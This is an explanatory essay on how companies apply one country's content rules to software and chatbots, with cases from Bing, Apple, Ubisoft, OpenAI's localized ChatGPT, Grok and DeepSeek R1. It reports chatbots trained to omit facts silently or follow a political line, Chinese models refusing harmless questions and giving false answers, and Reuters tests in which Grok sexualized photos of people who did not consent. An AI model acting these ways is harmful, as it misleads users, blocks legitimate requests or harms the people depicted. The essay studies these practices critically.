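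Overrides are usually fairer, since the company pays for the exception and it applies only in the region with the rule. But they need constant testing, as Microsoft found when its browser choice screen disappeared. They also leave the restricted material inside the product. In 2005 players of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* unlocked a sex scene that its developers had disabled but left in the files, and the American ratings board raised the game's age rating to adults only. A chatbot with a regional output filter has the same weakness, because the model behind the filter can still produce the blocked answer.

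### Outfits in "Genshin Impact" and swastikas in Germany

In January 2022, the Chinese company miHoYo used an override in its role-playing game *Genshin Impact*. It designed more modest outfits for four female characters, presumably to satisfy Chinese regulators. In China the new outfits replaced the originals. Players elsewhere got them free and could choose which to use.

miHoYo had to design four extra outfits and keep both sets working in later updates. Chinese players bore the other cost, since some had spent money on random draws to win these characters and could no longer see them as they had first appeared. For everyone else the Chinese rule produced a free gift. Ubisoft could perhaps have offered its beer bottles in the same way, although hardly anyone would have chosen them.

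The rule behind a regional version can itself change, as it did for games in Germany. Germany's criminal code bans the public display of Nazi symbols, with exceptions for purposes such as art and teaching. Films could use these exceptions, but after a 1998 court ruling the games industry assumed that games could not, so publishers made German versions. The German edition of *Wolfenstein II* (2017), in which the player fights Nazis who have conquered America, replaced the swastikas with other emblems and removed Hitler's mustache.

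In August 2018 the German ratings board announced that it would start considering the exceptions for games, case by case. The authorities had changed their reading of the law, but the law itself was the same. The next *Wolfenstein* game went on sale in Germany in 2019 with its swastikas.

The publisher could do this easily because it had never removed the symbols from the version it sold elsewhere. If it had applied the German rule worldwide, its artists would have had to make an uncensored version. Similarly, a company that has trained a country's restriction into the only model it offers has no current version without that restriction. It can go back to a copy saved before that training, but the copy will lack every improvement made since.

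### Why chatbot users might not object

Ubisoft's players were in an unusually good position to object when the company applied one country's rules to everybody, so the Siege case doesn't show that customers in general will punish a company for doing this. The players had used the old maps for three years and could compare the new ones with them. Ubisoft also announced the changes in advance and published pictures of them. A player in Toronto could look at the slot machine and the beer bottle, understand the difference immediately, and show it to thousands of others on Reddit.

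If a company trains its chatbot to leave out the crown prince's role in the Khashoggi murder to satisfy a regulator in Riyadh, a user in Toronto who asks about the murder has no older answer to compare with the one they get, and is unlikely to know what answers other users get. Even two users who compare their answers may attribute a missing sentence to the usual variation in a chatbot's wording. Outright refusals are easier to notice, and users would probably complain if a chatbot refused to discuss polls in every country where it was available.

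So an AI company that applies the strictest rule everywhere may get the savings Ubisoft hoped for without the complaints that made Ubisoft give up. To make objections possible, it could copy what Ubisoft did well in its announcement and publish, for each rule prompted by one country, a few questions with the model's answers before and after the change.

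## Bing and Apple: Chinese restrictions that affected users elsewhere

Ubisoft announced that it planned to show players everywhere the artwork it had changed for China. Microsoft and Apple also wrote restrictions for China, and some of these affected people in the United States, Canada and Taiwan, apparently unintentionally. This is leakage, where a rule meant for one region takes effect in another.

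### "Tank man" disappears from Bing

On June 5, 1989, the day after the Chinese army crushed pro-democracy protests in Beijing, an unidentified man stood in front of a column of tanks near Tiananmen Square. China censors the famous photographs of this "tank man". Microsoft's search engine, Bing, operates in China and follows its censorship rules. Yang and Ng (2024) reported in *Why Searches On Microsoft's Bing Look Different in China* that Bing uses a blacklist of websites, words and phrases.

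On June 4, 2021, the 32nd anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown, people outside China searched Bing for images of "tank man" and found none. *Microsoft says error led to no matching Bing images* (Dave and Menn, 2021) reported complaints from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Singapore, and Taipei Times (2021) added France and Switzerland. Bing advised people to check their spelling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024). Vice tried the search from an American connection and found that the image and video tabs were empty but the web results were normal.

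Microsoft blamed "accidental human error". Hours after the company acknowledged the problem, the search returned pictures of tanks from other parts of the world. The right photographs came back several hours later, and Techdirt notes that Microsoft never explained why its first fix produced the wrong ones. Perhaps it had unblocked the phrase but not yet the photographs, in which case two separate restrictions had affected users outside China.

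Microsoft also didn't say what the error was or how much of the Bing team worked in China (WTOP, 2021). A former employee told Dave and Menn that a significant share did, including some people who worked on image recognition. Senator Mitt Romney wrote to Microsoft's chief executive that he was worried about Chinese censorship spreading to America, KEYT reported. *Microsoft's Censorship of 'Tank Man'* (Feere, 2021), written for a group that campaigns for lower immigration, quotes Microsoft's reply, which attributed the error to "a team located in the US and China". That description doesn't explain what the team had been trying to do.

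David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group, said that moderators make terrible mistakes all the time, but that at worst Microsoft had hidden the photographs at the request of a powerful state. A mistake seems likelier. If Microsoft had wanted to keep Americans from seeing the photographs, it probably would not have left the web results in place or acted on the day when reporters were most likely to look. China usually tightens online censorship around the anniversary, according to Hong Kong Free Press, so Microsoft's staff may have been updating the Chinese rules that week. If one of them applied a new rule to every country, not just China, Bing would have behaved much as it did. Microsoft has not confirmed this.

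Yahoo and DuckDuckGo also stopped showing the photographs, because they use Bing's results. DuckDuckGo had no Chinese restrictions of its own, but it had to wait for Microsoft to fix the fault.

### Names missing from Bing's suggestions

Six months later, researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies internet censorship, tested another Bing feature, the searches it suggests as a person types. Bing bases these suggestions largely on what other people have searched for. Citizen Lab's report, *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), describes how the researchers looked for people whose names Bing would not suggest.

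The researchers took 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters from Wikipedia, choosing people whose articles had at least 1,000 views in a month. A program typed each name into Bing in three ways: without its last letter, in full, and in full with a space after it. Bing might have no suggestion for somebody obscure, so if it never suggested a name, the researchers checked how often people in that region had searched for it over the previous six months. They counted the name as censored if it had at least 35 searches.

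In the US English version, most of the missing names in English letters belonged to people connected with pornography or other erotic work. Bing also failed to suggest Dick Van Dyke, apparently because of his first name. To find out whether it was also filtering names that are sensitive in China, the researchers drew random samples of names that Bing did suggest and compared the proportions:

| Names tested in US English | Politically sensitive in China, among missing names | Politically sensitive in China, among suggested names | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
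|---|---|---|---|
| In Chinese characters | 30 of 32 | 11 of 120 | Less than one in a billion billion |
| In English letters | 11 of 641 | 1 of 120 | About 41 percent |
| Chinese names in English letters | 8 of 8 | 18 of 120 | About one in a million |

The result for all English-letter names is inconclusive because the erotic names obscure any effect of the political ones. The comparison in the last row avoids this problem by including only people with Chinese names. It also rules out that Bing is simply bad at Chinese names, since Bing suggested plenty of Chinese actors. The eight missing people included Xi Jinping, China's president, and Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor who warned his colleagues about COVID-19.

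Citizen Lab chose the threshold of 35 searches after seeing that names above it tended to fall into recognizable groups, so the exact counts should be treated with some caution. A later test, on May 18, 2022, avoids that problem. The researchers typed all 366 days of the year into Bing, from "january first" onward. In US English, "june fourth" was the only date for which Bing offered no suggestions. The version of Bing that people in China use for English searches gave the same result. In Canada, Bing offered suggestions for every date.

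People can still search for a name that Bing doesn't suggest, so a missing suggestion does less harm than with the photographs. But people do follow suggestions. Bing was suggesting "hillary clinton-age", with a hyphen that hardly anybody would type, and between October 2021 and April 2022 that search was more common than the same words with a space.

The restriction also affected people who never visited Bing's website. Windows uses Bing's suggestions in its Start menu, which offered none for "xi j" on a PC with its region set to the United States but did offer some on a PC set to Canada. DuckDuckGo also had no suggestions for "xi" followed by a space.

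### Why the names might have disappeared

When Citizen Lab compared 41 versions of Bing, the US version's search suggestions for names in English letters closely resembled those in China's English-language version and differed from those in the other versions. The two probably shared data, so censorship in China might have affected Americans indirectly. If Bing makes it harder for users in China to search for a dissident, fewer of them will, and the name may drop out of the suggestions in both countries.

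Citizen Lab points out that a shortage of searches can't be the whole explanation, because people in China have no reason to avoid searching for Xi Jinping. Bing suggested nothing for "xi jinping" but gave several suggestions when the user added an apostrophe. A shortage of searches would not produce that pattern, but a badly written filter that looks for the exact name could.

Citizen Lab doubted that Microsoft was deliberately censoring Americans to please the Chinese government, partly because the names missing from Bing's suggestions kept changing. Microsoft told Vice that it had fixed a "misconfiguration" affecting a small number of users. But when the researchers tested dates the day after Microsoft replied to them, "june fourth" was still missing. "Tank Man" had also been missing in December 2021, six months after the photographs returned to Bing's image search. Image search and suggestions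 probably had separate filters, and nobody seems to have checked the filter on suggestions after repairing the one on images. In a letter to Microsoft, Citizen Lab asked whether developers in China made filtering decisions for users elsewhere.

Citizen Lab saw two reliable remedies. Microsoft could stop censoring Bing in China, which would break Chinese law, or split Bing into two completely separate services. A split would be a fork, with the kind of duplicated work that Microsoft had spent years removing from Windows. Citizen Lab argued that a company may be unable to censor some users of a platform heavily without affecting the rest. Its evidence is a series of failures, including earlier ones at Skype and the Chinese messaging service WeChat. These show that leaks are common, but Citizen Lab was looking for leaks, so it did not count the restrictions that affected only the intended users.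 Some restrictions are also easier to contain. Netflix can remove a whole title in one country, whereas Bing has to filter suggestions that partly come from users in other countries.

### Words Apple would not engrave

Apple engraves short messages on some products for free. Its online store checks the text as the customer types and rejects some words, but Apple doesn't publish the list. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) reconstructed part of it for mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan, Canada and the United States.

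The store has six checking services, one for each region. In May and June 2021, the researchers submitted 505,902 words and phrases to all six, mostly taken from the blacklists of Chinese chat apps, games and streaming services. When Apple rejected a phrase, a program cut characters from each end, one at a time, until it had isolated the part that caused the rejection. For example, the program would reduce a long slogan containing 毛主席, "Chairman Mao", to those three characters. It then added other letters around those characters to see whether Apple rejected them only on their own or also inside longer text.

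This turned up 1,105 rules. The researchers could find a rule only if their collection contained something that broke it, so the real number is probably higher, especially in languages other than Chinese. Citizen Lab counted 1,045 rules for mainland China. The totals for Hong Kong and Taiwan below come from The Next Web's *Citizen Lab accuses Apple of censorship in product engravings* (2021), which gives a mainland total 30 higher than Citizen Lab's. The American total comes from 9to5Mac.

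| Region | Rules found | Political rules shared with mainland China | A phrase that Apple rejected there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 1,045 | 458 (all of its political rules) | "Human rights" |
| Hong Kong | 542 | 174 | "Freedom of the press" |
| Taiwan | 397 | 29 | "Chairman Mao" |
| United States | 170 | None | "Poo" |

Taiwan has its own government, and no law there requires a company to reject the names of Chinese leaders. Every Chinese-language rule in Taiwan also applied in Hong Kong, and every one in Hong Kong also applied on the mainland. It is much more likely that Apple started with the mainland list and deleted what seemed unsuitable than that it started with a short Taiwanese list and added to it. The lists for Taiwan and Hong Kong banned some words written in simplified characters that Apple would not engrave there, so nobody would have had a reason to add them.

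Shared lists had a milder effect in Canada, where Apple combined its American, British and French lists. Only the French list contained "Nazi", so customers in Canada could not have the word engraved on an iPad, although customers in the United States could.

### Where the mainland list came from

The Chinese government doesn't issue a standard blacklist, so each company has to write its own, and these lists usually overlap little. But Citizen Lab found four older lists containing long runs of consecutive entries, almost all of which Apple rejected. Coincidence on that scale is practically impossible, so Apple, or someone who supplied it with entries, must have copied from these lists or from an earlier list they were based on.

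Some entries made sense only in their original setting. One run of entries, from a mobile game, included obscene complaints about the game's customer service. Apple banned these complaints from engravings in Hong Kong and Taiwan too. The same run included the address of a South Korean singer's fan site that had been offline since 2005. Another run contained ten names with the surname Zhang, most of them with no clear political meaning. People in mainland China with one of those names could not have it engraved on an iPad.

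The day before the study came out, Apple's chief privacy officer, Jane Horvath, replied that Apple had no single global list, that its teams assessed local laws and "cultural sensitivities" in each region, and that the process was largely manual (Horvath, 2021). She added that the teams used "a range of sources" but that no third party or government agency had taken part.

Most of this is compatible with the findings. Apple did have separate lists, and a person can copy entries from another company's blacklist by hand without that company's involvement. The claim that teams assessed the rules is harder to believe, because a team that had done so would not have banned a defunct fan site from engravings in 2021. Each list needed an owner who could explain every entry, just as the responsible lawyer would explain each row in the table of polling bans suggested earlier.

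Citizen Lab repeated the test in February 2022 and reported in *Engrave Condition* that Apple had removed 31 rules in Taiwan, including all the political ones the researchers had found. Apple could do this without changing the mainland's list.

Apple kept the political rules in Hong Kong. A 2020 security law lets the police there order companies to delete content, but Citizen Lab found nothing in it that requires companies to filter content in advance, and knew of no other large American technology company that did. Apple had not answered a further letter by the time the follow-up appeared. The Hong Kong rules may have begun as leftovers from the mainland list, but after August 2021 Apple knew about them and chose to keep them. Citizen Lab thought it plausible, though unproven, that Apple wanted to please the Chinese government.

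### The flag that crashed an iPhone

Since at least early 2017, iPhones set to the China region have hidden the Taiwanese flag emoji, according to Slashdot's *Apple's China-Friendly Censorship Caused An iPhone-Crashing Bug*. In 2018 the security researcher Patrick Wardle found that the code that hides the emoji could crash phones in other countries.

A Taiwanese friend told Wardle that China seemed to have hacked her iPhone. Whenever she typed "Taiwan" or received the Taiwanese flag emoji, the app she was using closed. Wardle was skeptical until he saw it happen. Her phone was an American model with its region set to the United States. He traced the fault from the phone's crash report and described how on his website, Objective-See.

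Before handling the flag, the phone looked up its own region code and hid the flag if the code was CN, for China. On her phone the lookup returned nothing, although the settings menu showed the United States. The programmer had not allowed for an empty result, so comparing it with CN crashed the app. Apple told Wardle that this could happen only if a phone was in an unsupported state with no region code, so it probably affected few people. But anyone who could send a message to an affected phone could crash its messaging apps.

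Wardle's friend had the fault for more than two years. She fixed it by changing the phone's region to China and back, which presumably restored the missing region code. Apple fixed the fault for everyone in iOS 11.4.1, an iPhone operating system update that MacRumors (2018) covered in July. Wardle had suggested checking whether the region code was empty before comparing it.

Her problem came from the code that decided whether to apply the Chinese rule, not from the rule itself, since the flag was never hidden from her. Apple puts that code on every iPhone because each phone has to check its region to determine whether the rule applies. A fault in an exception for one country can therefore affect a user anywhere, as it can in the single worldwide version of Windows.

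Wardle concluded that the fault would not exist if Apple had not tried to appease the Chinese government. That is true, but the same mistake in code that chose between miles and kilometers would also have crashed the phone. The code lacked a fallback for when the phone's region was unknown. In that case, the phone should behave like the base version, which here means showing the flag.

### Testing where a rule should not apply

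Testers tend to check a restriction in the country it was written for. They might search for "tank man" from Shanghai, get no photographs and mark the test as passed. To find out whether the restriction also affects users elsewhere, someone has to run the same search from Chicago and check that the photographs appear. After each update, Microsoft could have searched the American version of Bing for every term on its Chinese blacklist and looked for any that had stopped returning results. It would have needed separate tests for image search, video search and suggestions.

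That test would have been less useful for Apple's engravings, because Taiwan's political rules may have been there from the start, with no sudden change to detect. Apple needed to compare its lists for Taiwan and mainland China. Citizen Lab had to guess half a million times from outside, but an Apple employee with both lists could have found the shared entries in minutes, then asked someone in Taipei why each was there. When a chatbot has learned a restriction in training, its developer has no such lists to compare.

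Neither method would have found the flag fault. A phone set to China would have hidden the flag and one set to the United States would have shown it, as intended. To find the fault, the tester would have had to try a phone with no region set.

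## ChatGPT and Grok: rules that change by country

Apple and Microsoft kept their Chinese blacklists private, so outsiders had to reconstruct them by testing. OpenAI has published rules for what it may change about ChatGPT in a given country. The protection these rules give a user depends on who provides the chatbot.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. Under the program, the company offered to help governments build data centers and to provide "customized ChatGPT to citizens", adapted to each country's language and culture. It aimed for ten projects in the first phase. The company presented the program as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it defined partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control.

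In February 2026 OpenAI explained which of its rules would apply to these national versions. The strictest, which it calls red lines, cover every use of its models, including versions made for governments. OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for persecution, mass surveillance, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. It also rules out manipulation, large-scale exclusion and "eroding participation in civic processes", and commits to protecting users' privacy.

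OpenAI makes further promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT. These include that localization will not change the substance or balance of the facts. Users should also have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which presumably includes the right ambulance number. Every answer with a legally required omission should include a notice of the omission that does not reveal what was left out.

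OpenAI will also identify anything it adds to an answer. Governments sometimes demand additions. In Singapore, for example, ministers can order a website to display a correction next to a statement they consider false. A chatbot that presented a minister's correction as its own finding would mislead people more than one that left information out.

### How the Model Spec ranks these rules

The promises rest on the Model Spec. In the edition of October 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) promised that localization in its consumer products would never override any principle "above the 'guideline' level", except to comply with the law. The Spec has five levels of authority:

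- **Root:** nobody can override these rules in a conversation, not even OpenAI.
- **System:** only OpenAI can change them.
- **Developer:** a company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can change them.
- **User:** users and developers can change them, but only with an explicit instruction.
- **Guideline:** a hint is enough. Someone who asks the model to talk like a pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing.

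The rule that the model should be objective is at the user level, so the promise protects it. But another rule, "No topic is off limits", is only a guideline. In OpenAI's example for this rule, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the model should describe the protests and massacre of 1989 rather than change the subject or offer a few paragraphs on the square's cultural significance.

Read literally, the promise would let OpenAI drop that guideline in one country. The user-level rule against lying would probably still prevent this in its consumer products, because it also forbids withholding facts that would materially change what the user believes. OpenAI could remove the doubt by moving the guideline up one level.

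The 2025 wording very probably still applies after the October 2026 revision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and reported that the red-line section was unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. OpenAI also released two smaller updates between the 2025 edition and this revision, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to localization in either.

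In the February policy, OpenAI promises a notice in every affected answer. In the 2025 Spec, it commits more loosely to "further transparency" when it adapts a model significantly, for example because of local laws. OpenAI could therefore weaken the promise about notices without changing the Spec, and someone who compared only editions of the Spec would miss the change.

### The student version in Estonia

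OpenAI described the Estonian pilot in a single sentence of its February policy. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, the edition for schools and universities. OpenAI gave no results and did not explain how it built the version. It also said it was exploring pilots with other countries.

The pilot's local teaching methods could change an answer a great deal without changing any facts, which easily fits OpenAI's promise. For example, if a student asks for the solution to an equation, the ordinary ChatGPT might solve it, while a school version might ask the student to try the first step.

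A harder case is a student in Tallinn who asks how Estonia became part of the Soviet Union in 1940. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied and annexed the country, whereas Russian officials maintain that Estonia joined legally. Under the Spec, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, so the ordinary ChatGPT should also describe an occupation. The local version could add Estonian names and dates without changing the substance. If it left out that Russia disputes this account, it would change the balance.

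Yet OpenAI's promise about balance may not cover the Estonian version. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encourages but does not require administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its promises to consumers. Schools administer ChatGPT Edu, so they probably belong in this group, even though OpenAI announced the pilot and the promises on the same page. There is no sign that anyone in Estonia wants to slant the answers, but OpenAI could settle the question by stating that the promises apply to students too.

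### The version for the UAE

OpenAI has confirmed much less about its version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates than people usually assume. Its officials told Albergotti that the fine-tuned model was for the government's own use. The reports of a local political outlook and speech restrictions came from unnamed people familiar with the plan. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. That account does not show that OpenAI agreed, and the details were still being worked out when the report appeared.

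OpenAI's method is also only partly known. According to Albergotti, the company adds new layers through further training because retraining the whole model for a local market would cost too much. It can also use small adjustments to draw out what the model already knows of a dialect. A separate problem is whether such training can be limited to its intended subject.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to be accommodating. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the government's national security adviser, chairs G42, OpenAI's partner in the project. G42 also backs MGX, a fund that invested in OpenAI in October 2025. These ties don't prove that OpenAI made a political concession, but they are a reason to want evidence beyond the company's own statements.

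By November 2026 OpenAI was working openly with Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported a series of agreements, signed after the crown prince met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* reported that the four agreements covered government services, energy, investment and education. Abu Dhabi also started a pilot in which AI helps check food imports against regulations, while officials make the final decision on each application.

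A senior official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership began early in the year, around the time Albergotti's report came out. It is still unclear whether the agreements include the version Albergotti described. The agreements are with one emirate, whereas Albergotti wrote about a version for the national government, and there is little need for a tool that checks food imports to follow a political line.

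Some OpenAI customers in the UAE have an arrangement called UAE inference residency, under which the model runs on computers in the country. GPT-6.1 Terra, released on October 26, 2026, does not support this arrangement, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which relays the company's announcements. OpenAI plans to retire the older GPT-5.6 Terra from its work and coding tools on December 23, but customers with the arrangement will keep it for now. The restriction is unrelated to politics and depends on where the model runs, not where the user is, so an office in Dubai without the arrangement can use the newer model. Customers who need a local setup are getting updates later than everyone else, as buyers of Japanese Windows once did.

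### Which promises would bind a government's version

In 2018 a court in the UAE sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist, to ten years in prison over his social media posts. Suppose three people ask ChatGPT why he was imprisoned.

A user in Dubai who opens the ordinary ChatGPT should get the same full answer as a user in Boston, unless OpenAI concludes that Emirati law forbids part of it. In that case, the answer should include a notice such as "Some information about criticism of the government is missing because of Emirati law". Albergotti reported that OpenAI would keep offering the ordinary ChatGPT in the UAE, adapted only where the law prohibits certain content. But if the law is broad, such as a ban on anything that harms the state's reputation, this exception can be so large that the notice may be most of what the user gets.

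The third person is a civil servant in Abu Dhabi using a version built for the government. For that person, the commitments look quite different:

| OpenAI's commitment | Ordinary ChatGPT in Dubai | Version for the government's own use |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution or mass surveillance | Applies | Applies |
| No manipulation or eroding of civic participation | Applies | Applies |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Applies | Probably only encouraged |
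| Same substance and balance of facts | Applies, except where the law requires otherwise | Probably only encouraged |
| A notice when the law removes something | Applies | Probably only encouraged |

The word "probably" is needed because OpenAI has not published the terms of any such version. Under the Spec, the consumer promises do not bind companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models or organizations that subscribe to ChatGPT. A government department would most naturally fall into one of these groups.

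For those groups, the Spec openly allows political slant. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the correct response argues against the policy. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Its usage policies forbid some kinds of deliberate deception, but developers otherwise have broad latitude. A developer could presumably tell the model to explain Mansoor's imprisonment from the Emirati government's point of view.

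A government that used the model to find and punish people like Mansoor would clearly cross OpenAI's red line against persecution. It is much harder to say when a government's political position becomes manipulation. A ministry that publishes its view under its own name isn't manipulating anyone, since readers know whose view it is, but if the same view came from a product called ChatGPT, many people would take it for the answer that everyone gets. OpenAI has not said when it would count this as manipulation.

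The stakes also depend on who uses the version. A civil servant who asks about Mansoor at work already knows the government's position. But OpenAI for Countries offered customized versions to citizens, and if the UAE put this one on a public website, the consumer promises would apply or not depending on whether OpenAI or the government was providing it. The policy would be stronger if it required the notices on any version open to the public, regardless of who provides it.

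OpenAI answers that people can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent version. This is a real safeguard as long as ordinary ChatGPT remains legal and available in the country. People also need to know that the two versions differ, which they would have learned from a notice.

### Grok's restriction by location

OpenAI wrote its policy before most of its regional versions existed, whereas Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its chatbot, Grok, during a scandal. Around the start of 2026, people were using Grok, which is built into the social network X, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

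Governments reacted within days. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same on January 11. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on January 12, and California's attorney general announced another investigation on January 14.

That same day, X announced two restrictions. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and this applied to everyone. X would also use location gating to stop Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". X did not name the jurisdictions.

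Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok. They submitted photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked for sexualized versions, telling Grok that the person shown did not consent. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests (82 percent) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67 percent) in late January. With so few requests, the drop may be due to chance. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was posting fewer of these images, so the restrictions had some effect.

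The European Commission opened its own investigation on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok within about three weeks of blocking it, after X promised safeguards.

An image produced in London could have had at least three causes. X might have left Britain off its list, it might have failed to detect that the reporter was in Britain, or the program that checks images might have missed this one. Each needs a different fix, and an outsider can't tell them apart without the list. The first is quite possible, because in January sharing such images was already a crime in Britain, but the new offence of creating them didn't take effect until February. A lawyer could have decided either way that month on whether Britain counted as a place "where it's illegal".

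Gating by location is also questionable. Google has to show different borders in India and China because their laws conflict, but no country requires a chatbot to undress people without their consent. X could have applied the strictest rule everywhere, as it did for editing by Grok's account. Users elsewhere would have lost some legal images, such as a consenting adult's own swimsuit pictures, but a local restriction doesn't cover users abroad, who may edit photographs of people in the restricted country. A woman in Manchester gains little from a British restriction if someone in a country without one can make the image and post it on X, where people in Manchester can see it.

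### Notices and outside checks

| Version | What users learn about a local restriction | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | OpenAI promises a notice in each affected answer | Anyone can ask the same question in two countries and look for unexplained differences |
| Estonian student version | OpenAI has announced that local curricula and methods shape it | Someone with a student account can compare it with the ordinary ChatGPT |
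| UAE government version | OpenAI has made no specific promise | Very little, unless the government opens it to the public |
| Grok on X | X announced that a restriction exists, but not where | Journalists can test it with their own photographs, but cannot tell which countries X meant to include |

A notice on an answer is more useful than an announcement because people see it when they need it. But the system can show a notice only if it detects that the answer is incomplete. If it doesn't, users can't tell the answer from an unrestricted one. OpenAI would have to test for missing notices and for notices on answers that omit nothing.

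Outsiders already have some tools for this. OpenAI dedicates the Model Spec to the public domain, so anyone can compare its editions as Mowshowitz did. In March 2026 OpenAI also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a few examples each. A researcher could run the objectivity scenarios in Boston and Dubai, add questions about people such as Mansoor, and report where the answers differ. OpenAI warns that the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which also includes memory, monitoring and other layers, so the researcher would need to test ChatGPT as users in each place receive it.

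OpenAI could let an outside auditor put the same questions to a version that only a government can use, and publish the results. It could also publish the instructions it gives the model for each country. These would show whether OpenAI had told the model in writing to follow a political line, but not what fine-tuning had changed.

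## DeepSeek R1: retraining a model built under another country's rules

In 2025 Perplexity and Microsoft retrained DeepSeek R1, a model that a Chinese company had trained under Chinese rules, to answer political questions it usually avoided. OpenAI, by contrast, starts from a model it trained itself when it adapts ChatGPT for a country.

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the R1 model on January 20, 2025. It performed about as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. People outside China who downloaded it also got restrictions meant for users in China.

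### What Chinese rules require

China's main rules for chatbots took effect on August 15, 2023. Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The rules also prohibit, among other things, content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launching publicly. In 2024, 238 services completed this registration. Companies must also screen out illegal content and retrain their models to stop producing it.

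These terms are broad, so each company has to work out which questions they cover, much as Apple had to write its own list of words it would not engrave. The regulator has audited chatbots by asking them politically sensitive questions and looking for a high rate of acceptable answers. During a 2025 campaign, one company, BaiChuan, stopped using questionable sources of training data, and another, 360, improved its blocking of political and pornographic content.

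A company can put these restrictions in the model's weights, in a separate filter or in both. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) describes a safety check that the company uses in its own app and began offering to outside developers on November 13, 2026. The check reviews the user's message and the model's answer, and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. DeepSeek tells developers who serve the public to switch it on and to meet their other duties, such as registering the model and labeling AI output. Someone who downloads a DeepSeek model and runs it in Ohio doesn't get that filter, but the model still has any restrictions it learned in training.

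### How often Chinese models refused

Pan and Xu drew up 145 questions about Chinese politics in June 2023. Many concerned protests or dissidents that the Chinese government had censored on social media or Wikipedia. The researchers put the questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, released between 2023 and 2025, and asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

BaiChuan's model refused to answer 60 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, and ChatGLM, the least restricted Chinese model, 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models checked for accuracy. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison, as a Japanese scientist known for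 work on nuclear weapons. A false answer like this is worse than a refusal because someone who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt it.

Training data could also explain the refusals. The Chinese government has censored the internet for decades, so a model trained on Chinese websites may have learned less about these subjects. If that were the main cause, the models should have refused far more often in Chinese than in English. They did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese companies were restricting particular subjects on purpose. Pan and Xu caution that they compared existing models and could not prove that the rules caused the refusals. For example, ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the rules took effect,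 refused less, but its academic origins might also explain that.

The restrictions therefore applied to people well outside China, including those who wrote in English. They also affected harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions on nearby rocks praise Mao Zedong.

### Two retrained versions of R1

Perplexity, an American AI search company, released its retrained version of R1 in February 2025 and named it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, in April. The figures below come from Perplexity's *R1 1776*, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* and a news article, *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*.

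| | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 40,000, on some 300 topics censored in China | About 350,000 on topics with reported biases, and 110,000 on safety |
| Company's test of sensitive questions | More than 1,000 questions in several languages | 3,300 questions in 11 languages |
| Share answered after retraining | 100 percent | 99.3 percent |
| Effect on reasoning, according to the company | None | None |

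The original R1 had censored around 85 percent of the questions in Perplexity's test, so the retraining clearly worked. But each company wrote its own test, and a score of 100 percent means only that the judges found no evasion in that set of questions, not that the answers were right. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that Perplexity did not disclose where its model answers came from. Their source matters because, on a question such as whether Taiwan is a country, whoever writes the answers also decides what counts as unbiased.

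Perplexity checked whether the retraining had damaged the model's other abilities. On 30 hard problems from an American mathematics competition, its score fell from 81 to 80 percent, too small a change to be meaningful. Microsoft later tested R1 1776 and found a "significant regression" on school mathematics problems in Chinese. The retraining, which was meant to change answers about politics, may have caused this decline, but Microsoft did not explain the cause and was promoting a competing model. The four public tests in the article on Perplexity's version are all in English, so they would not have revealed a problem that appeared only in Chinese.

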